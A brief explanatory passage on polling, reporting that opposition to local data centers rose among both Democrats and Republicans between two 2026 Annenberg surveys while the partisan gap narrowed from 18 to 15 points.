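An issue can become more prominent without dividing voters further. Between Annenberg's two surveys in 2026, opposition to local data centers rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. The gap between the parties shrank from 18 points to 15 during months of public argument about data centers.
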